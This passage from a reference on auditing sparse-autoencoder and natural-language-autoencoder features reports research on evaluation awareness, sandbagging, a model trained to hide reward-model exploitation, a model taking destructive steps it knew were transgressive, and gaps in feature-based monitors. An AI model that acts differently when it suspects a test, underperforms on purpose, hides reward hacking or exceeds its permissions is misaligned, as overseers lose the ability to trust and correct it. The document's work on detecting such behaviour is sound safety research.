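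If misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress a feature named "AI safety", the result is hard to interpret. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised a test, or the feature may carry some of the model's reasons for behaving well. In the second case, suppressing the feature would cause misbehaviour even when the model does not suspect a test. Researchers can therefore separate the two explanations by repeating the edit in scenarios that the model does not recognise as tests. They also need matched controls to rule out general damage to the model.

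*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a smaller experiment, used a system prompt to make a model underperform, then tested whether steering with automatically named features restored its performance. Some features named for evaluation awareness or underperformance restored more of the lost performance than unrelated features did. Features named for expertise or truthfulness worked about as well, so the recovery was not specific to awareness of a test. The author warns that steering may simply have added noise that disrupted the instruction to underperform.

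In 2026 named features became one of several tools for safety investigations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them as a practical method, along with attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, lists features named "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It explains that Anthropic looked for the causally important features using gradient attributions, which only estimate the effect of an edit.

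Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses of the later model Claude Mythos 5 that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it takes reckless or destructive steps for a user. If the evidence for such a claim is that a "guilt" feature fires, the natural hard negative is the same action taken with the user's permission. If the feature also fires there, it may be responding to the kind of command rather than to a violation.

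*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the most recent figures, which come from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

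The definition is causal, but the score depends on a judge's reading of the evidence and does not require an edit. A model might represent a scenario as a test just before refusing a request it would have refused anyway. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43 percent is therefore best read as the share of transcripts with internal signs of a link. To estimate how often behaviour would have differed, researchers would have to run the same scenarios with the awareness reduced.

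### Natural language autoencoders

A dictionary can represent only the concepts for which it has features, and someone still has to name them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both steps by translating a whole activation into text. Their system has two parts, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover h. Training reduces the error

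L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the share of variance that the text recovers, which reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Even if the reconstruction is accurate, the text may not mean what it seems to mean, because the two parts could develop a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is evidence against such a code.

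A more serious problem is that many descriptions contain false details about the text the model is reading. Broad claims about its theme are right more often than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means:

| Hypothesis from the descriptions | Check | Result |
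|---|---|---|
| Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | Search the training data | Translated prompts paired with answers left in the original language |
| Claude ignored a tool's wrong answer, 492, because it had already worked out 491 | Trace autoencoder features with an attribution graph | An "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature |
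| Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" | Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steer | The rhyme changed about half the time |
| Claude knew that even numbers earned a reward | Change "reward" to "penalty" and steer | More odd numbers than with a random vector |

The training-data search is the strongest check because it does not depend on the model's internals and could easily have found nothing. The attribution graph relies on named features, but names such as "ends in 91" are easy to verify.

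The last two checks use the reconstructor, so they are less independent. The researchers pass the original and edited descriptions through it and steer with the difference Δ:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The reward experiment is the more convincing of the two, because the edited words did not include the answer that became more common. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

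For evaluation awareness there is no record of the model's true belief to compare with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect the belief in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The measure behaved as expected in three experiments:

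- It exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions it was 4 percent.
- Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on six evaluations, and steering away lowered it.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

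The steering result may not reflect a change in the model's belief. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser could have detected the vector itself. The other two experiments do not have this problem, but exam-like wording could produce descriptions that mention a benchmark even if the model draws no conclusion from that wording.

The 4 percent figure comes from 2 of 50 sessions, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so evaluations only slightly above 5 percent are not clearly different from ordinary use. The measure also magnifies small rates because it counts a transcript as aware if the description of any of 50 tokens mentions a test. If each description had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, about 39 percent of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend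 using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

An auditing exercise compared natural language autoencoders with a sparse autoencoder. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases of reward models, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. AI agents had to discover the underlying motive. Some agents using natural language autoencoders succeeded without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, so testing the names of its features would not have revealed the motive.

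### Tests for monitoring and for steering

These investigations used features in four ways, each of which needs different evidence.

| Use | Evidence about firing | Evidence about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Flag single responses | Recall on real cases of the behaviour, and false positives on innocent responses in the same setting | Not needed |
| Compare versions of a model | A difference that holds on new prompts and newly trained models | Not needed |
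| Change behaviour | Useful for finding candidates | Effects at several strengths, compared with matched controls, and side effects on other tasks |
| Find out whether a belief drives behaviour | Agreement with another measure of the belief | A change in behaviour when the edit reduces the belief, and none where the belief is absent |

A feature used as a monitor must be tested on cases that contain the behaviour itself. The "deception and betrayal" feature would score well on news stories about fraud, but that test would miss its failure in the party game. If a monitored feature doesn't fire, that is also weak evidence that a response is safe, since the dictionary may lack the relevant feature or, as with absorption, another feature may fire in its place.

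A feature that is inactive during the behaviour may still be able to steer it, as in the toy model described earlier. The social-bias study shows that the greater risk is an unintended change, so a team that steers with a "gender bias" feature also has to measure age bias.

Compute requirements also affect the choice of monitor. Once a dictionary exists, checking a named feature takes little computation at each token. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for more than about ten thousand tokens of a single transcript. An auditor could use it on a few suspicious passages to find out what to look for, then test whether a feature or probe that needs less computation detects the same thing across the rest.

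## What an audit should report

There is no widely accepted standard for reporting tests of named features. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe the same gap across interpretability research. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism. A third study found both explanations partly right, but the first two studies had used methods whose results could not be compared. Puri and colleagues found a similar problem in naming features, where each method came with its own criteria for success.

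Several groups have proposed formats for audit reports. Two suit autoencoder features particularly well. One is organised by the claim a researcher wants to make, and the other by the strength of each test and the resources it requires.

### Grading evidence by claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that researchers make about features and describe what would count as weak, moderate and stronger evidence for each.

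| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is accurate | It fits selected activating examples | It predicts firing on unseen positive and negative examples | It survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Predictions that generalise and are well calibrated, with checks for confounding and leaked data |
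| The feature has a role in the model's computation | It fires alongside other features, or a poorly controlled edit changes behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Changes to the input's meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

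Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so a single study can offer stronger evidence for a description and weak evidence for control. In the records behind their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues also distinguish "unassessed" from "explicitly not evaluated" and "not applicable", and count none of these as a negative result. An audit needs the same distinctions, because a reader may mistake a blank cell for a failed test.

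### Ordering tests by cost

Bal lists four levels of validation, with the cost and the blind spot of each.

| Test | What it establishes | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with a known concept direction | The decoder direction points the right way | Lowest | Whether the feature ever fires for the concept |
| Fired fraction | The feature fires when the concept is present | Near zero | Whether it also fires on other things |
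| Ablation specificity | Removing the feature affects this concept more than others | Moderate | What steering does, and what happens on other kinds of text |
| Steering specificity | Adding the direction affects this concept more than others | Moderate | Whether the feature fires for the concept |

Specificity is the change in the target output divided by the average absolute change in the other outputs. A value near 1 means the edit affected the target about as much as it affected the other outputs on average. In Bal's small check on GPT-2, the seven matched features had a median ablation specificity of 1.63, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 5.34. That interval is too wide to distinguish a targeted effect from general damage. High cosine similarity also doesn't show that a feature is specific to one concept. In the same check, one feature was the closest match for 8 of the 83 concepts,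 including astronomy, cryptography and law.

Bal's levels are easier to apply than the table by Lamsiyah and colleagues because each one is a specific measurement that takes a known amount of work. But they start from a concept whose direction the researcher has already estimated, so they never test a written name, and they include neither hard negatives nor matched controls. Bal also presents the levels in order of increasing causal strength, although the last two do not fit that order. In his toy model, ablating some features had no effect on a concept that those same features could steer very precisely.

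The claim-based table covers names and controls but sets no thresholds, so two auditors could disagree about whether a control was adequate. The proposals work well together because a researcher can use the first to decide what evidence a claim requires and the second to decide which test to start with.

### A reporting table

The table below is this reference's own combination of these proposals and the controls from earlier sections, not a published standard. The last three columns show which lines a claim about monitoring, steering or mechanism needs. A mechanism claim here means that the unedited model uses the feature to compute the named concept.

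| Line | What to report | Monitoring | Steering | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and model | Versions of the model, autoencoder and software; layer; feature number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naming data | Exact name, text source, choice of passages, number of draws, explainer and judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firing on held-out text | Precision and recall separately, with recall for weak and strong activations | Yes | Optional | Yes |
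| Firing at the natural rate | How often the feature fires in the intended setting, and precision at that rate | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| Hard negatives | False-positive rate for each kind of hard negative | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Causal influence | Type and strength of edit, tokens edited, readout, and the effect beside matched controls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect agreement | The judge's accuracy beside chance, number of trials, and choice of comparison features | No | Yes | Yes |
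| Side effects | Changes on unrelated tasks at the same strength | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number tested | Every feature, name and strength tried, how the reported ones were chosen, and any correction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intervals | A 95 percent interval for each result, and what varied between the samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An audit should report which feature and model it tested, because small technical differences can change a count. When Bal ran the same audit on Linux and on Windows, the degraded autoencoder had 3 silent features among 18 matches on one system and 4 among 19 on the other. Retraining changes more than switching operating systems does, so Bal recommends repeating the causal tests for each new version of an autoencoder.

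*Naming data.* Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for reporting naming scores, which covers the text source, the sampling method, the number of independent draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. An audit should also name the judge, which their list omits. They used the same judge throughout and acknowledge that changing it could also affect the scores. The audit should also report how many features were excluded. When they required ten activating passages per feature, they lost about half of the features from one of their two models.

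One suggested stability check repeats the scoring on new random draws and measures how much the highest-scoring features overlap. A ranking passes if the overlap is at least twice what chance would produce. This threshold is very low for anyone choosing individual features. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so two rankings could pass with only one feature in common. Reporting the number of shared features makes such weak agreement obvious.

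*Firing.* An F1 score needs its precision and recall beside it, because very different names can have the same F1. On a test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + q)

where r is recall and q is the share of silent passages that the judge wrongly accepts. An F1 of 0.92 could mean a recall of 0.85 with no false positives, or perfect recall with 17 percent false positives. For a feature that fires in one passage per thousand, precision in ordinary text would be 100 percent in the first case and 0.6 percent in the second.

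*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 instead of accuracy because features are usually inactive. But for each feature, the test set contains 50 passages that activate it and 50 that don't, so the F1 scores don't reflect that imbalance either.

Hard negatives should test the most plausible alternative names for a feature. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, which assesses autoencoder features against criteria from five disciplines, points out that a "deception" feature might instead respond to formal language with negation, or to long sentences. It suggests sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases as tests. A good audit would state which alternatives it tested, since no set of negatives can cover them all.

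*Causal influence.* Guo and colleagues suggest reporting the share of an edit that lies outside the directions covered by the recorded activations, where those activations are a poor guide to the edit's effect. They also state which analyses they planned in advance and which they added after seeing results. Auditors should do the same, because researchers who have seen the data can easily find an edit strength or readout that supports the feature's name.

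An audit should report the number of features tested. Ablation and steering do not correct for this number, as Enkhbayar notes, so ten good examples out of 12 are much stronger evidence than ten out of 12,000.

### Matching the evidence to the use

An audit of a feature used as a monitor can omit the three causal lines, but its firing tests must use text from the setting where people will rely on the monitor. Bal advises against triggering any automatic action directly from a feature's activation, or from its absence, and would use features only to send cases for closer review. This advice is sensible for most current features because few audits report precision at realistic rates.

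For steering, the firing lines become necessary only if the system steers when the feature fires and leaves the model alone otherwise.

Both uses also need a comparison with simpler methods. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe trained directly on activations, using the same labels as the autoencoder method. For steering, the natural baseline is a direction computed from the average difference between two sets of activations. In CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, such a direction scored 84.5 and a similar one built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two directions came from different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the cause of the whole gap, but the result is still relevant to a team choosing a steering method.

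A mechanism claim requires almost every line of the table, but completing the table does not prove the claim. The audit also has to rule out dormant pathways, redundancy and absorption, using the follow-up tests described earlier. If a mechanism claim fails, the other claims may still hold. For example, a feature can remain useful for steering even when the explanation of how the model uses it is wrong.

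*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses three labels for these stages. A feature associated with a concept is a "candidate". It becomes a "validated" read-out after passing validation and matched-control tests, and a "causal" feature only if it also passes intervention tests. These check both whether the model's output depends on the feature and whether adding the feature moves the output in the expected direction. Such labels help readers if the audit fixes the criteria in advance. The audit should still report the individual results, because none of the labels fits a feature that steers well but rarely fires.

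### Why one combined score hides disagreement

An audit should report input and output scores separately, because they show what a feature can be used for. Of the two features from the first section, "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0, which makes it good for detecting its word, while "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, which makes it good for producing its word. Averaging the scores would make features easier to rank, but it would hide this difference by giving both features about 0.41. A harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low, would give both about zero and make them look useless for any purpose.

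Separate scores can also reveal why a name fails. Puri and colleagues use four of them:

- *Clarity* is the test described earlier, which checks whether text written from the name activates the feature.
- *Responsiveness* measures whether natural passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than passages that do not.
- *Purity* measures whether strong activations are reserved for the concept. It averages precision over all possible activation thresholds.
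- *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the feature makes the model write more about the concept.

The name "belt", the earlier example of low clarity, has high responsiveness and purity, so it is nearly right and only needs to be more specific. Another feature reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity and means that rewording its name would not help much.

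Optimising a single score can make others worse. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores. These descriptions had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was lower.

Each separate score still needs scrutiny. Faithfulness is

max(R_best − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_best is the highest share at any strength tested. Taking the best of several strengths favours lucky results. Suppose the true share is always 10 percent, so the feature has no effect. With five strengths and 20 continuations at each, the score would still average about 0.1. An audit can avoid this by choosing the strength on separate prompts, or by giving matched controls the same choice of strengths.

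### An invented audit: "apology"

The feature and results in this example are invented. An explainer has named the feature "apology", and a researcher hopes to use it to detect apologies and to make a model apologise more often.

| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| Firing on held-out text, balanced test | F1 of 0.92 |
| Firing at the natural rate | Not measured |
| Hard negatives | Not measured |
| Causal influence | Ablation changes the target log-probability no more than matched controls do |
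| Effect agreement | The judge picks the steered text in 14 of 40 three-way trials: 35 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 22 to 51 percent, against 33 percent by chance |
| Side effects | Not measured |

The feature's name passes the balanced firing test. The researcher must measure the feature's precision at the natural rate before anyone uses it as a monitor. The results don't support any causal claim, so the researcher should not say that the feature makes the model apologise.

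On the scale used by Lamsiyah and colleagues, this is moderate evidence for the description. A feature that responds only to "sorry" could do well on the balanced test, because random silent passages rarely contain the word. Stronger evidence would require hard negatives such as "I'm sorry for your loss" and "a sorry state of affairs", which contain "sorry" but do not apologise. The researcher should also test recall on apologies without the usual words, such as "I should never have said that".

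The causal results leave open whether the feature has an effect. Chance would give about 13 correct answers in 40 trials, so 14 is no evidence of agreement, but the upper end of the interval is compatible with a judge that recognises about a quarter of the steered texts. The test was also too small to find a moderate effect reliably. To beat chance at the two-sided 5 percent level, the judge would need at least 20 correct answers, and a judge with a true accuracy of 50 percent would reach that number only about 56 percent of the time. With about 70 trials, the same judge would beat chance 80 percent of the time.

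An audit may find that ablating a feature has no more effect than ablating matched controls. The estimated difference could be precise and close to zero, or very noisy, so the audit should report it with its uncertainty interval. It should also report the fraction of ablation prompts on which the feature fired, in case the feature was silent on most of them.

### What to test first on a small budget

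Of the useful checks, the fired fraction takes the least compute. It alone accounted for all 17 features that had no ablation effect in Bal's original toy-model experiment. Reading the decoder direction through the logit lens also takes almost no compute, and may reveal an effect missing from the feature's name.

The audit should next report a balanced naming test. Testing a feature on 100 passages costs about 0.6 cents at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama 3.1 70B. Using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge cost about nine times as much and gave a similar distribution of scores, so the money is usually better spent on more passages. A very small judge may be too inaccurate to justify the savings. In a test by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking a concept, while the 3-billion-parameter model Llama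 3.2 matched it on 77 percent. Agreement fell to 45 and 10 percent on passages that expressed the concept partially, so those passages deserve human review.

The intended use should determine how to spend the remaining money. For a monitor, hard negatives should come first, because a few dozen can show that a name is wrong for almost no money. A name that passes should then be tested on a large sample of ordinary silent passages. Suppose "apology" fires in one passage per thousand and has a recall of 0.9. To be reasonably confident that its precision is at least 50 percent, the researcher would need about 3,300 random silent passages with no false positives. At the same price per passage, this would cost about 20 cents. Testing all the features in a dictionary of 131,000 this way would cost roughly $25,000, so it is worth doing only for features that someone plans to use.

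Intervention attribution can shorten the list of steering candidates with little compute. The researcher can then steer the remaining few at several strengths and read some of the output before using a judge. If the text is broken or unrelated to the name, there is no reason to run 70 formal trials. Under the three-way design described earlier, with 12 texts of up to 25 tokens per trial, those trials would require generating up to 21,000 tokens for the target feature, plus the comparison texts.

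Researchers with little money can make better use of their ablation runs by selecting features for their effect on the intended output, relative to matched controls, than by keeping the features with the largest effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that in some models, a few extremely large activation values dominate the variance, and the features with the largest ablation effects are often the ones that reconstruct this dominant component. Many of these features do not reappear when the autoencoder is trained from another seed.

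A mechanism claim takes the most work to support and is often unnecessary. A team that only wants to sort documents or shift a model's tone can leave the claim out of the audit and say so.
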